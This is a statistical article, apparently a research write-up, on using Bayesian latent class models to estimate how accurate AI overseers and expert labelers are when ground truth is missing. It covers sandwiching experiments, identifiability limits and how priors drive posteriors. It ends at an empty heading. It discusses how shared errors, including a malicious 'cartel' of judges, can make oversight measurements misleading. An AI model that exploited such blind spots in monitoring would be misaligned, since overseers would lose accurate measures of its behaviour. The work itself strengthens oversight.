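# Prior dependence in Bayesian latent class estimates of expert and overseer accuracy

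## Scoring overseers against experts who can be wrong

A latent class model is a statistical method for estimating how accurate several judges are when the right answers are unknown. Medical researchers use it to assess tests for infections that no test detects perfectly. It also suits AI oversight, where people or AI systems check the outputs of other AI systems and even experts sometimes make mistakes. The Bayesian version combines the judges' verdicts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the judges beforehand. When several independent judges rate every item, the prior's influence shrinks quickly as items are added. But oversight experiments usually have only the overseer and one expert, or perhaps two, and then the prior can strongly affect the estimates however many items the researchers collect.

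### The experiment

Researchers collect a set of items, each an AI output with an unknown true status, such as whether a proof is valid or a plan is dangerous. An overseer, who may be a person, a person with an AI assistant, or an AI system working alone, gives a verdict on every item. A specialist judges the same items, and the researchers use these judgements, called expert labels, as the reference. The overseer's score is the share of items on which the verdict matches the expert label.

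One well-known version is called sandwiching. As *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes it, a non-expert who could not check a strong model unaided supervises it using some technique, and an expert evaluates the result. The closer the non-expert comes to what expert supervision would achieve, the better the technique.

A Google DeepMind experiment shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the reference labels. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had raters mark 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model as accurate or inaccurate. A rating counted as correct if it matched a golden label, the majority verdict of three trained raters. An AI fact-checker was correct on 87.7% of the sentences. Giving its low-confidence items to unaided people raised the figure to 89.3%, and showing those people the evidence that the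 AI had found raised it to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues checked some of the golden labels by hand and found them very accurate, which is reassuring but does not give an error rate. If each trained rater were right 90% of the time, and they erred independently, the majority would still be wrong on 2.8% of the sentences, which is more than the two percentage points that the evidence added.

The largest suite of this kind, from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), has a similar gap. It contains 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, so each item has nine overseer judgements but only one reference answer. The paper required datasets to have at least 90% label accuracy. That threshold is sensible, but it allows up to 10% of labels to be wrong, and the measured effects of AI assistance were much smaller. One form of assistance lowered the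 raters' accuracy from 62.5% to 61.7%, and the other raised it to 64.5%.

### Why expert labels are few

Expert labels are expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist's labels, on tasks that can take several hours each. It also notes that researchers use AI judges to save on human labels, but then need human labels to check whether the judge is any good. The paper's method for choosing which items to label needs 32.5% fewer labels than random selection, but it still treats the human score as the truth.

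Spending more on experts does not help much when the right specialist does not exist. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) observe in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* that experts specialize in ever narrower fields. A cardiologist can confidently rule out heart disease without being able to name the disease a patient has. There may be nobody who can fully label an item that spans several fields.

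Researchers assign few experts to each item. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 5,062 mathematical proofs written by AI models and graded by 13 judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection for it. Most proofs had one judge. About 10% had two, who agreed 90.4% of the time.

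*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used even fewer people. Its three experts were interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI models. The study covered 16,384 "features", recurring patterns that a tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model's internal activity. The experts judged whether an automatically written explanation fitted a feature and, if not, what had gone wrong. They each worked for about two hours at $70 an hour and together gave a final category by hand to 233 features. Of these, 200 have one expert label, 20 have two and 13 have three. At that pace, labelling every feature once would take about 360 hours.

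In *DECODE* the experts are the people under test, so here they count as the overseers. The reference is a label that one of the paper's authors settled on after reading a language model's reasons for its own choice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this label reflects the author's interpretation and is not independent ground truth. The experts' hand-made labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 against it on macro-F1 (an average over the categories, where 1 is perfect). We can't tell from the score alone how much of the shortfall is due to the experts' errors and how much to the author's. The experts also differed among themselves, with a Cohen's kappa between .481 and .663 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

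An older design used two experts per question as a filter. GPQA, from 2023, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. According to a later description in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field matched the answer key on 65% of the questions, or 74% after an allowance for mistakes identified in retrospect. The "Diamond" subset keeps the 198 questions that both independent experts answered correctly and the majority of skilled non-experts got wrong. The filter gives an answer key with fewer errors, but it also makes the two experts' accuracy on Diamond 100% by construction, so the subset can't be used to estimate how often experts err on questions of that difficulty.

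### Why agreement is not accuracy

An item is positive if the output really has the fault the overseer is looking for. Prevalence is the share of items that are positive. A judge's accuracy is the probability that the judge's verdict matches the truth. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive verdict on a positive item, and specificity is the probability of a negative verdict on a negative item.

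The split matters because a single accuracy figure changes with the mix of items. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) includes a small model that judged whether answers were correct, so "positive" means correct. It accepted about 88% of the correct answers and 79% of the wrong ones. The same judge would be 81% accurate on a test set where 90% of the answers are correct, and 55% accurate on an evenly split set.

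Experts can also be more prone to one kind of error than the other. Most disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus arose because one judge had overlooked an error in the proof, which suggests imperfect sensitivity more than false alarms.

Now consider what the match with an expert label measures. With yes-or-no verdicts, two judges agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. The overseer is accurate when both are right and also when the overseer alone is right. Subtract one from the other and an exact relation follows:

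agreement − overseer's accuracy = P(both wrong) − P(overseer right, expert wrong)

When the expert gets an item wrong, an overseer who is correct therefore loses a point, and one who makes the same error gains a point. Only these items determine whether agreement overstates or understates the overseer's accuracy. Agreement overstates it if the overseer errs on more than half of them and understates it if the overseer errs on fewer than half.

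A constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* illustrates the sizes involved and applies directly to oversight. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are flawed. The expert catches half of these and never raises a false alarm. The overseer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and so judges 880 outputs correctly.

| Outcome on 1,000 items | Errors independent | Errors on flawed items correlated (0.4) |
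|---|---|---|
| Both flag the item | 80 | 96 |
| Only the overseer flags it | 160 (80 truly flawed) | 144 (64 truly flawed) |
| Only the expert flags it | 20 | 4 |
| Neither flags it | 740 (20 truly flawed) | 756 (36 truly flawed) |
| Agreement with the expert | 82.0% | 85.2% |
| Overseer's true accuracy | 88.0% | 88.0% |

If their errors are independent, the overseer's apparent sensitivity is correct at 80%, but its apparent specificity is 82.2% instead of 90%, because 80 flaws that the overseer caught and the expert missed are counted as false alarms. If the overseer tends to miss the same flawed outputs as the expert, its apparent sensitivity rises to 96%, even though it is no better at finding flaws.

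Real diagnostic studies also show the downward bias. In *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, a study of tests for the gut infection campylobacter, treating bacterial culture as the truth lowered the apparent sensitivity and specificity of every test evaluated, because culture misses some infections. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* reports the same underestimation where the test and its reference both depend on experts' unreliable readings. The size of the underestimation varied with prevalence and kappa, so no fixed correction will work.

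In the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 judged proofs and matched the human labels 90.8% of the time, which Dekoninck and colleagues call on par with human performance. They also estimate that a single human judge errs on about 5% of proofs, by solving 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p² for the error rate p, which assumes that the two judges err independently. If the 5% is right and applies to the labels GPT-5 was scored against, GPT-5's true accuracy is about 95.3% if its errors are independent of the experts' errors, and 85.8% if it repeated every expert error. The 5% may be too low, because two judges who overlook the same subtle gap still agree with each other, and that agreement lowers the estimate.

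The bias often nearly cancels when researchers only compare two overseers, such as one with AI assistance and one without. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference caused limited bias in estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity. The bias was strong only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's errors and the other test's did not.

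AI assistance can create this problem. If the expert who writes the reference relied on a model, the expert may share its mistakes with assisted overseers but not with unassisted ones. Shi and colleagues found that, on questions the AI model got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when raters chose from a list of the model's suggested answers. Some judges of the Open Proof Corpus also saw AI-written summaries of possible problems in a proof. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether these judges agreed more often with the model that wrote the summaries, and found no significant difference. That is good evidence against a large effect, but the errors that the judges and the model share could still change while their overall rate of agreement stays the same.

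### A model with the truth left out

Much work on AI judges still sets these difficulties aside. For example, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for an AI judge's sensitivity and specificity but estimates both by treating human evaluations as the truth. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) puts it, such a procedure measures agreement with the annotator, not with the latent correctness of the answer.

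A latent class model separates the two by giving each item an unobserved true class and treating each judge's verdict as a noisy reading of that class. The analyst uses the pattern of agreement and disagreement to jointly estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity and the probability that a given case is truly positive, as *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis* explains for medical tests.

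The usual version adds conditional independence: once the truth about an item is fixed, one judge's error says nothing about the other's. Write π for prevalence, Se₁ and Sp₁ for the overseer's sensitivity and specificity, and Se₂ and Sp₂ for the expert's. An item can draw a positive verdict from both judges in two ways. It may be truly positive and both catch it, or truly negative and both raise a false alarm. Adding the two gives

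P(both positive) = π · Se₁ · Se₂ + (1 − π) · (1 − Sp₁) · (1 − Sp₂)

In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0 = 0.08, which corresponds to the 80 items in the first row. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the formulas for the other three pairs of verdicts, which follow the same pattern. When only the overseer's verdict is positive, the expert's terms become 1 − Se₂ and Sp₂, and the result is 0.16, half from true positives and half from false positives.

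Conditional independence must be justified in each application. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* defends it for three typhoid tests in Nairobi by arguing that some react to the bacterium's antigens and others to the patient's antibodies. Two people who read the same proof have no such separation, because a gap that is hard for one to see is probably hard for the other.

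*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows that if the expert's error rates are known and conditional independence holds, one can solve algebraically for the judge's error rates, provided that the expert says "correct" at different rates for correct and wrong answers. In practice the expert's error rates are also unknown, which is why Bayesian methods are used.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

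Bayesian analysis describes every unknown quantity by a probability distribution. The prior is that distribution before seeing the data. The likelihood of a set of values is the probability of the collected data given those values. The posterior, the distribution after seeing the data, is the product of the prior and the likelihood, rescaled so that the total is one. *Transrenal DNA-based diagnosis of Strongyloides stercoralis (Grassi, 1879) infection* applies this method to three tests for a parasitic worm, with a Beta distribution as the prior for each unknown.

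A Beta distribution suits an accuracy because it covers the values from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b). It is easiest to read as an imagined earlier sample in which the judge was right a times and wrong b times. Beta(18, 2) is like having seen the expert judge 20 items with known answers and get 18 right. Its mean is 90%, and 95% of its probability lies between 74% and 99%. Beta(180, 20) has the same mean but represents 200 imagined items, so the same share of its probability lies between 85% and 94%. On this reading, even a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), counts as two items.

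When the truth is available, the analyst adds real observations to the imagined ones in the prior. If the analyst starts from Beta(18, 2) and the expert then gets 40 of 50 checkable items right, the posterior is Beta(58, 12), with a mean of 83%. After 5,000 such items, the 20 imagined observations would hardly affect the estimate.

In a latent class model, the analyst can't count correct verdicts because nobody knows which ones were right. The data are the four counts of paired verdicts. Their likelihood is proportional to the product of the four pair probabilities, each raised to the power of its count, and the analyst multiplies it by a prior on all five unknowns. In the example, the overseer alone flagged 160 items. If the prior favors a very high sensitivity for the expert, the model treats most of these items as the overseer's false alarms, whereas a prior favoring a much lower sensitivity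 makes many of them correct catches. The counts can't show which prior is right, because a flawless expert, a prevalence of 10% and an overseer with a specificity of 82.2% would produce exactly the same four numbers.

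## What one or two expert labels per item can determine

The four counts in the last example fit equally well with an expert who makes no errors and one who misses half the flaws. Collecting more items would not distinguish between the two, because both imply the same frequencies in a sample of any size.

A quantity is identified if the distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, ask whether an analyst who knew that distribution exactly, without sampling error, could in principle recover the parameters. The identification region is the set of values that fit the distribution equally well. A quantity is partially identified if its region is smaller than its possible range but contains more than one value.

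### Counting the unknowns

When n judges each give a yes-or-no verdict on an item, 2ⁿ patterns of verdicts are possible. The pattern frequencies add up to one, so 2ⁿ − 1 of them are free to vary. A latent class model that assumes conditional independence has 2n + 1 unknowns: the prevalence and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

| Verdicts on each item | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
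| One expert | 3 | 1 |
| One expert and the overseer, or two experts | 5 | 3 |
| Two experts and the overseer, all errors independent | 7 | 7 |
| The same three judges, with the experts' errors correlated | 9 | 7 |

One expert's labels give only one number, the share of items flagged. A share of 10% could mean that 10% of the items are flawed and the expert is perfect, that 20% are flawed and the expert catches half of them without false alarms, or that no items are flawed and the expert has a specificity of 90%.

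A second judge adds two frequencies and two unknowns, so there are still two more unknowns than frequencies. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) gives the example of 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who were tested for infection with the worm Strongyloides. A stool examination was positive for 40 people and a blood test for 125, with 38 positive on both. If the stool examination is perfect, 25% of the refugees were infected and the blood test has a specificity of 29%. If the blood test is perfect, 77% were infected and the stool examination misses 70% of infections. Both sets of values fit the counts exactly. Under conditional independence, an analyst who knew any two of the five unknowns could solve for the other three.

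Two experts without an overseer are in the same position. The error rate of about 5% for judges in the Open Proof Corpus was estimated from only two judges per proof. This was possible because the calculation removed the surplus unknowns by using a single error rate for both judges and for valid and invalid proofs.

With three judges there are as many free frequencies as unknowns, but this does not guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three classes and four yes-or-no judges that has infinitely many solutions, even though it has 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies. For two classes, they use a theorem of the mathematician Joseph Kruskal to prove that three judges are enough. A judge counts as 2 if the rate of positive verdicts differs between positive and negative items, and as 1 if the rate is the same. The theorem requires the three values to add up to at least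 6, so all three judges must be informative. If one guesses, the sum is 5 and the analyst effectively has only two judges.

Allman and colleagues call such a model generically identifiable, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero in the parameter space. A judge who is barely better than guessing is not technically an exception but would help little in a sample of realistic size.

The recovery works through covariances. For two judges whose errors are independent, the covariance of their verdicts (coded 0 and 1) is

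covariance = π(1 − π) · (Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1) · (Se₂ + Sp₂ − 1)

Three judges give three such equations. Hanada and Futami (2026) explain in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* that these covariances and a statistic that measures how all three verdicts vary together determine the prevalence up to a swap of the two classes. The average verdicts then give each judge's error rates.

The swap remains because renaming every positive item "negative", and vice versa, does not change how often the judges give each combination of labels. It turns a prevalence of 20% into 80% and a good judge into one who is usually wrong. The analyst can rule it out by assuming that a particular judge is better than chance.

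Conditional independence is harder to justify. Dendukuri and Joseph relax it by adding a covariance to the probability that both tests are positive on an infected person, making it Se₁ · Se₂ + covariance. They add a second covariance for uninfected people. They explain that a severe infection is easier for any test to detect. Similarly, some gaps in a proof are easier for every reader to see. For two experts and an overseer, the two covariances bring the number of unknowns to nine. Dendukuri and Joseph say that classical methods that allow for dependence need at least four tests. In the refugee data, which had only two tests, allowing for dependence raised their median estimate of the prevalence from 76% to 85%.

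### One expert and the overseer

The smallest useful case has two unknowns. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration and come from no experiment.

Each item is a question with one right and one wrong answer, shown in random order. The expert and the overseer each choose an answer. An item is positive if the first answer is right. The random order makes the prevalence 50%, and judges who ignore position err equally often on positive and negative items, so their sensitivity and specificity both equal their accuracy. Researchers can check whether a judge ignores position, because a judge who favors one position will choose it on more than half of the items.

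Write e for the expert's accuracy and o for the overseer's, both above one half. Suppose that they agree on 80% of the items and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

e · o + (1 − e)(1 − o) = 0.80

Doubling both sides and subtracting one gives

(2e − 1)(2o − 1) = 0.6

The design cuts the unknowns from five to two, but it also leaves the agreement rate as the only informative frequency, because each judge chooses the first answer half the time whatever their accuracy.

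If the expert is never wrong, the overseer's accuracy equals the agreement rate, 80%. The overseer's accuracy is 83.3% if the expert's is 95%, 87.5% if the expert's is 90%, and 100% if the expert's is 80%. The expert's accuracy can't be lower than 80%, since the overseer's would then have to exceed 100%. The identification region for each accuracy therefore runs from 80% to 100%, and the data identify only the product on the left of the equation.

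The less accurate the expert is, the more accurate the overseer must be, because the two disagree on 20% of the items, and the more of those disagreements the expert's errors explain, the fewer are left for the overseer's. An analyst who chooses a skeptical prior for the expert therefore also chooses a favorable one for the overseer, perhaps without meaning to. The data can't even show which judge is more accurate. If the expert's accuracy is 88.7%, the overseer's is the same, and if the expert's is lower, the overseer is more accurate.

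Hanada and Futami construct a similar case in which two annotators agree on 62% of the items. Either annotator's accuracy can be anywhere from 62% to 100%, with the other's falling as it rises, without changing the four verdict frequencies of 31%, 19%, 19% and 31%. They point out that running the fitting algorithm longer can't recover the missing information.

The same difficulty arises when an overseer reports probabilities. Hanada and Futami consider a single annotator and a predictor whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the annotator's rate of positive labels rises linearly from 35% at a score of 0 to 65% at a score of 1. The predictor's probabilities are then off by an average of 12.5 percentage points if the annotator is right 80% of the time, and 15.6 if the annotator is right 90% of the time. The scores and labels have the same joint distribution in both cases,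 so here too, assuming a worse annotator implies a better predictor.

### A second expert

Now add a second expert from the same pool, with the same accuracy e, who agrees with the first on 82% of the items. If the experts' errors are independent, the formula for agreement gives

(2e − 1)² = 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64

so e is 90%, and the first equation then puts the overseer's accuracy at 87.5%. The region has shrunk to a point.

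It opens again if the experts tend to miss the same things. Let c be the covariance of the two experts' errors, the same for both positions of the right answer, and let the overseer's errors remain independent of both experts'. The equation becomes

(2e − 1)² + 4c = 0.64

A larger covariance c between the experts' errors explains more of their agreement, so less of that agreement is evidence of accuracy. If c is zero or positive, expert accuracy e can be anywhere from 80% to 90%, and overseer accuracy o can be anywhere from 87.5% to 100%.

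| Expert accuracy | Correlation of the experts' errors | Items on which both experts are wrong | Overseer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1% | 87.5% |
| 85% | 0.29 | 6% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 0.44 | 11% | 100% |

No test of fit can distinguish these rows, because in each one all three judges agree on 71% of the items, the overseer dissents from two agreeing experts on 11%, and each expert is the lone dissenter on 9%. The rows differ in how often the overseer's lone dissents are right, which is about 8% of the time in the first row, about half the time in the second, and always in the third.

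The data constrain the upper end of the expert's range much more tightly than the lower end. When two experts disagree on a yes-or-no item, exactly one of them is wrong. Disagreement on 18% of the items therefore means an average error rate of at least 9%, so e can't exceed 91%, however the experts' errors are correlated. The estimate under independence, an error rate of 10%, is close to this minimum. Similarly, the judges in the Open Proof Corpus disagreed on 9.6% of the proofs they shared, so their average error rate on those proofs must be at least 4.8%, and the estimate was about 5%. When two experts agree often, assuming independence gives an accuracy estimate close to the highest value consistent with their disagreement rate.

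A second expert still narrows the range of possible overseer accuracies. With one expert, it was possible that the expert was perfect and the overseer was 80% accurate. The experts' disagreements rule that out, and if their errors are not negatively correlated, the overseer is at least 87.5% accurate. This assumes that the overseer's errors are independent of the experts' errors.

### Comparing two overseers

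Many oversight experiments mainly ask which of two protocols works better, and this can be easier to answer than how accurate either is. Suppose that an overseer using a second protocol agrees with the same experts on 74% of the items. If o₂ is that overseer's accuracy,

(2e − 1)(2o₂ − 1) = 0.48

Dividing the first protocol's equation by this one removes the expert's accuracy:

(2o − 1) / (2o₂ − 1) = 0.6 / 0.48 = 1.25

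| Expert accuracy | First overseer | Second overseer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.0% | 74.0% | 6.0 |
| 95% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 6.7 |
| 90% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 100% | 90.0% | 10.0 |

The first overseer is better in every row. The data identify this ranking and the ratio of the two overseers' margins above chance. The gap in accuracy is only partially identified, and lies between 6 and 10 points. The lower bound is the raw difference in agreement. If the analyst also uses the two experts' agreement with each other, and allows their errors to be positively correlated, the range narrows to 7.5 to 10 points.

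Items need not be balanced for a ranking of this kind. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, prove the general version of the example's equation. With verdicts coded as +1 and −1 and errors independent, the covariance between judges i and j is

(2bᵢ − 1)(2bⱼ − 1) · 4π(1 − π)

where b is a judge's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. When two overseers judge the same items against the same expert, the expert's term and the prevalence both cancel from the ratio of their covariances.

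This ranks the overseers by balanced accuracy, which may not be the ranking the researchers want. If 10% of outputs are flawed, an overseer with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% has a balanced accuracy of 85% and judges 81% of outputs correctly. Another with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% has a lower balanced accuracy, 77.5%, but judges 91.5% of outputs correctly. In the running example, balanced accuracy equals the proportion judged correctly because half the items are flawed.

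The ranking also requires the expert to be better than chance, since the order would otherwise reverse. The expert must also be equally accurate on the items each protocol covers. Using the same items for both protocols, or assigning items at random, meets this requirement. The two overseers' errors may be correlated, because the ratio uses only their agreement with the expert. If their errors were independent, the second overseer could serve as a third judge. Errors shared by two experts don't invalidate the ranking either.

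An overseer who shares errors with the expert can reverse the ranking. The relation between agreement and accuracy from the previous section, which holds whether or not errors are independent, can be rearranged as

o = agreement + (1 − e) − 2 · P(both wrong)

Suppose the expert is 90% accurate. Under independence, the first overseer repeats one in eight of the expert's errors, so both are wrong on 1.25% of the items and the overseer's accuracy is 87.5%. If the overseer instead repeats half of the expert's errors, both are wrong on 5% of the items and the overseer's accuracy falls to 80%, the same as that of the second overseer, whose errors are still independent. If the first overseer repeats more than half, the second is more accurate, although its agreement rate is six percentage points lower. If the first repeats every error, its accuracy is 70%.

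Parisi and colleagues analyze one source of shared errors, a "cartel" of judges who all try to reproduce some target other than the truth. Their cartel is malicious, but the same mathematics applies when an expert and an assisted overseer both follow the same AI model's suggestions, apart from random slips. Agreement between the two then measures how closely each follows the model.

Suppose that the first overseer and the expert both follow the model, whose accuracy is m, while the second overseer works alone. The ratio of 1.25 must then be multiplied by (2m − 1)², and the ranking reverses if the model is right less than 94.7% of the time. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time and the expert always accepts its suggestion, the assisted overseer is 74% accurate and the unassisted one 80%, but a researcher who trusted the agreement rates would conclude that assistance had helped.

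Real experts and overseers are unlikely to follow a model so closely, so 94.7% is not a threshold to apply in practice. But the calculation shows that a shared source need not be poor to reverse a ranking. With many judges, an analyst can detect that some share a source, because the covariances no longer all factor into one term per judge. With only three judges, almost any set of positive covariances can be factored this way, so the analyst would see nothing wrong.

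### Dropping independence altogether

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what can be learned from a panel of AI judges whose errors may be dependent in any way. They doubt independence because language models share training data, benchmarks and alignment procedures.

Their own data give reason to doubt that the models' errors are independent. On 1,000 items with expert-adjudicated toxicity labels, three older models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2) had sensitivities of 79.5%, 66.2% and 34.5%. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same toxic item about 4.5% of the time, but they did so 14.2% of the time. All three also flagged the same non-toxic item 4.3% of the time, compared with about 0.3% expected from their measured specificities under independence.

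The quantity Chen and colleagues study is the prevalence, which they write as θ. Let u be any pattern of verdicts, from any number of judges. Its frequency p(u) is a mixture of its frequency q₀(u) on negative items and its frequency q₁(u) on positive ones:

p(u) = (1 − θ) · q₀(u) + θ · q₁(u)

Setting both q₀ and q₁ equal to p proves that θ is not identified. The right-hand side becomes (1 − θ) · p(u) + θ · p(u), which equals p(u) for every θ from 0 to 1. The observed verdicts are therefore always compatible with judges whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and such verdicts carry no information about how many items are positive. Adding judges doesn't help, because the proof holds for any number of them.

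The same argument covers the overseer's accuracy. Let θ be the share of items the overseer gets right, and let q₁ and q₀ be the verdict frequencies on the items it gets right and wrong, respectively. Any accuracy from 0 to 100% then fits the data. In the running example, if the experts and the overseer are all required to be better than chance, any overseer accuracy above 50% remains possible, even with the second expert's labels.

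Some plausible assumptions are too weak to narrow the range of possible prevalence values. For example, an analyst might assume that positive items receive at least as many positive verdicts as negative items do. Chen and colleagues examine several versions of this assumption and show that prevalence could still be anywhere from 0 to 1 under all of them, because "at least as many" permits equality. Requiring strictly more positive verdicts changes little unless the analyst also specifies how many more.

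They then prove that no statistical procedure can get around the problem. Suppose a procedure produces 95% confidence sets, meaning that the set contains the true prevalence in at least 95% of samples, whatever that prevalence is and however the judges behave. This must hold even if the judges ignore the truth. In that case the verdicts have the same distribution at every prevalence, and so do the confidence sets. Each possible prevalence must therefore be in the set in at least 95% of samples.

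The average length of the set is therefore at least 0.95 out of a possible 1. If the procedure always reports an interval, that interval can miss each endpoint in at most 5% of samples, so in at least 90% of samples it contains both 0 and 1 and covers the entire range. The result holds for any number of items.

Nobody believes that experts' verdicts are unrelated to the truth, which is a fair reason not to treat the full range as a serious estimate. Chen and colleagues themselves say that their non-identification result is valuable for the discipline it imposes on applied work, not for its mathematical novelty. That discipline requires the analyst to make an explicit assumption strong enough to exclude the uninformative case. Conditional independence among three informative judges would be enough. Lower limits on a judge's sensitivity and specificity, measured on items with known answers,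 would also be enough, though they usually leave a range rather than a point.

A Bayesian analysis of the same verdicts can give a much shorter interval without contradicting the theorem, because its 95% is a probability given the analyst's prior and the data. The interval is not guaranteed to have 95% coverage at every possible prevalence.

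## Why the posterior stops narrowing as items are added

In the running example, an agreement rate of 80% fits every overseer accuracy from 80% to 100%. A Bayesian analysis still returns a posterior for that accuracy. The posterior narrows at first as items are added, then settles into a fixed shape. *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models* (Gustafson, 2009) explains where that shape comes from.

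### Splitting the parameters

Gustafson first replaces the unknowns θ, which here are the expert's accuracy e and the overseer's accuracy o, with two parts, φ and ψ, that together carry the same information. The part φ contains exactly what is needed to determine the distribution of the data, and ψ contains the rest. In the running example, φ is the agreement rate and ψ can be e, and we can solve for o from the two.

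The prior for the two parts is p(φ) · p(ψ | φ). Since the data depend only on φ, the likelihood is p(data | φ), and multiplying it by the prior gives

p(φ, ψ | data) ∝ p(data | φ) · p(φ) · p(ψ | φ)

After rescaling, the first two factors are the posterior of φ, so

p(φ, ψ | data) = p(φ | data) · p(ψ | φ)

The last factor is the conditional prior, which is the distribution of ψ that the analyst's prior already implied for each value of φ. The data don't affect this factor because all pairs (e, o) with the same agreement rate have the same likelihood, and multiplying by equal likelihoods doesn't change their relative probabilities.

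This equation holds for any number of items, and only p(φ | data) changes as items are added. Because φ is identified, its posterior concentrates around the true value φ₀, with a spread that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n items. The full posterior therefore approaches the conditional prior at φ₀ and stops narrowing.

Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, states the result formally. Suppose that the prior is smooth and has a total probability of one, that the items are independent draws from the same distribution, and that φ can be estimated at the usual 1/√n rate. Then, as n grows without bound, the posterior of θ converges to a distribution in which φ equals φ₀ with certainty and everything else follows the prior conditional on φ = φ₀. For the unidentified part,

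p(ψ | data) → p(ψ | φ₀)

This is the limiting posterior. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2018) traces it to Gustafson and the econometrician Dale Poirier, and credits Moon and Schorfheide (2012) with a rigorous proof. They prove convergence in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The convergence therefore applies to every probability statement an analyst might make, as well as to the mean and the interval.

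### The limit in the running example

Suppose the analyst gives e and o independent uniform priors from 50% to 100%. Every pair of accuracies is then equally likely before the data arrive. To find the conditional prior of e, take all the pairs whose agreement rate lies in a narrow band, from 80% to 80.1%. At a fixed e, a small change in o changes the agreement rate by 2e − 1 times as much. The band therefore covers 0.1 percentage points of overseer accuracy if the expert is perfect, but about 0.17 points if the expert is 80% accurate. A uniform prior gives each value of e a probability in proportion to that width:

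p(e | agreement = 0.8) = 3.92 / (2e − 1), for e between 0.8 and 1

The constant 3.92 is 2/ln(1/0.6), which makes the total probability one. The median is 88.7%, and the central 95% interval runs from 80.4% to 99.4%. The overseer's accuracy has the same limiting posterior, because the priors and the agreement equation are symmetric in the two judges.

The limiting posterior differs slightly from the prior truncated to the identification region. The truncated prior would be flat from 80% to 100%, with a median of 90%. The posterior also includes the factor 1/(2e − 1), which makes lower expert accuracies somewhat more probable.

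The standard error of the agreement rate is √(0.8 × 0.2/n), or 2 percentage points with 400 items and 0.2 points with 40,000. The identification region is 20 points wide in both cases. If the observed agreement is exactly 80%, the posterior for the overseer's accuracy develops as follows:

| Items | Standard error of the agreement rate | 95% interval for the overseer's accuracy | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
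| 400 | 2 points | 79% to 99% | 21 points |
| 40,000 | 0.2 points | 80% to 99% | 19 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 80.4% to 99.4% | 19 points |

A hundredfold increase in items would normally make an interval ten times narrower. Here, 39,600 extra items remove about two points.

*On the Bayesian analysis of a non-identifiable Binomial model* (Marchand, 2026) gives exact formulas for a close relative of this example. The data are a count of successes, and the probability of success is the product of two unknowns with uniform priors from 0 to 1. One example would be outputs that must pass two independent checks, where researchers record only whether each output passed both. The narrow-band argument applies here too, so if 60% of outputs pass both checks, each check's own pass rate p has a limiting density proportional to 1/p between 60% and 100%.

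Gustafson found the same pattern when he reanalyzed real data from 307 patients with coronary artery disease, in three groups defined by sex and weight. Each patient had an exercise stress test and a heart scan. Neither test is perfect, and his model allows their errors to be correlated. He fitted it once to the full counts and once with every count divided by four, as if there had been only about 77 patients. The posteriors were hardly wider with the smaller counts, whereas in an identified model with a reasonably large sample, cutting the data to a quarter roughly doubles the width of the posterior.

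Before paying for more items, an oversight team can divide its counts by four and refit the model. If the interval for the overseer barely widens, quadrupling the number of items will probably not narrow it much.

The heart model does not split cleanly into φ and ψ, so Gustafson approximates its limiting posterior by simulation. His method draws some parameters from the prior, solves for the others and weights each result by its prior density. As the paper describes it, the method omits the counterpart of the factor 1/(2e − 1), and in the running example it would return the flat distribution from 80% to 100%. The exact widths it produces are therefore somewhat uncertain. The comparison with a quarter of the data does not depend on this method.

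### Two analysts who never converge

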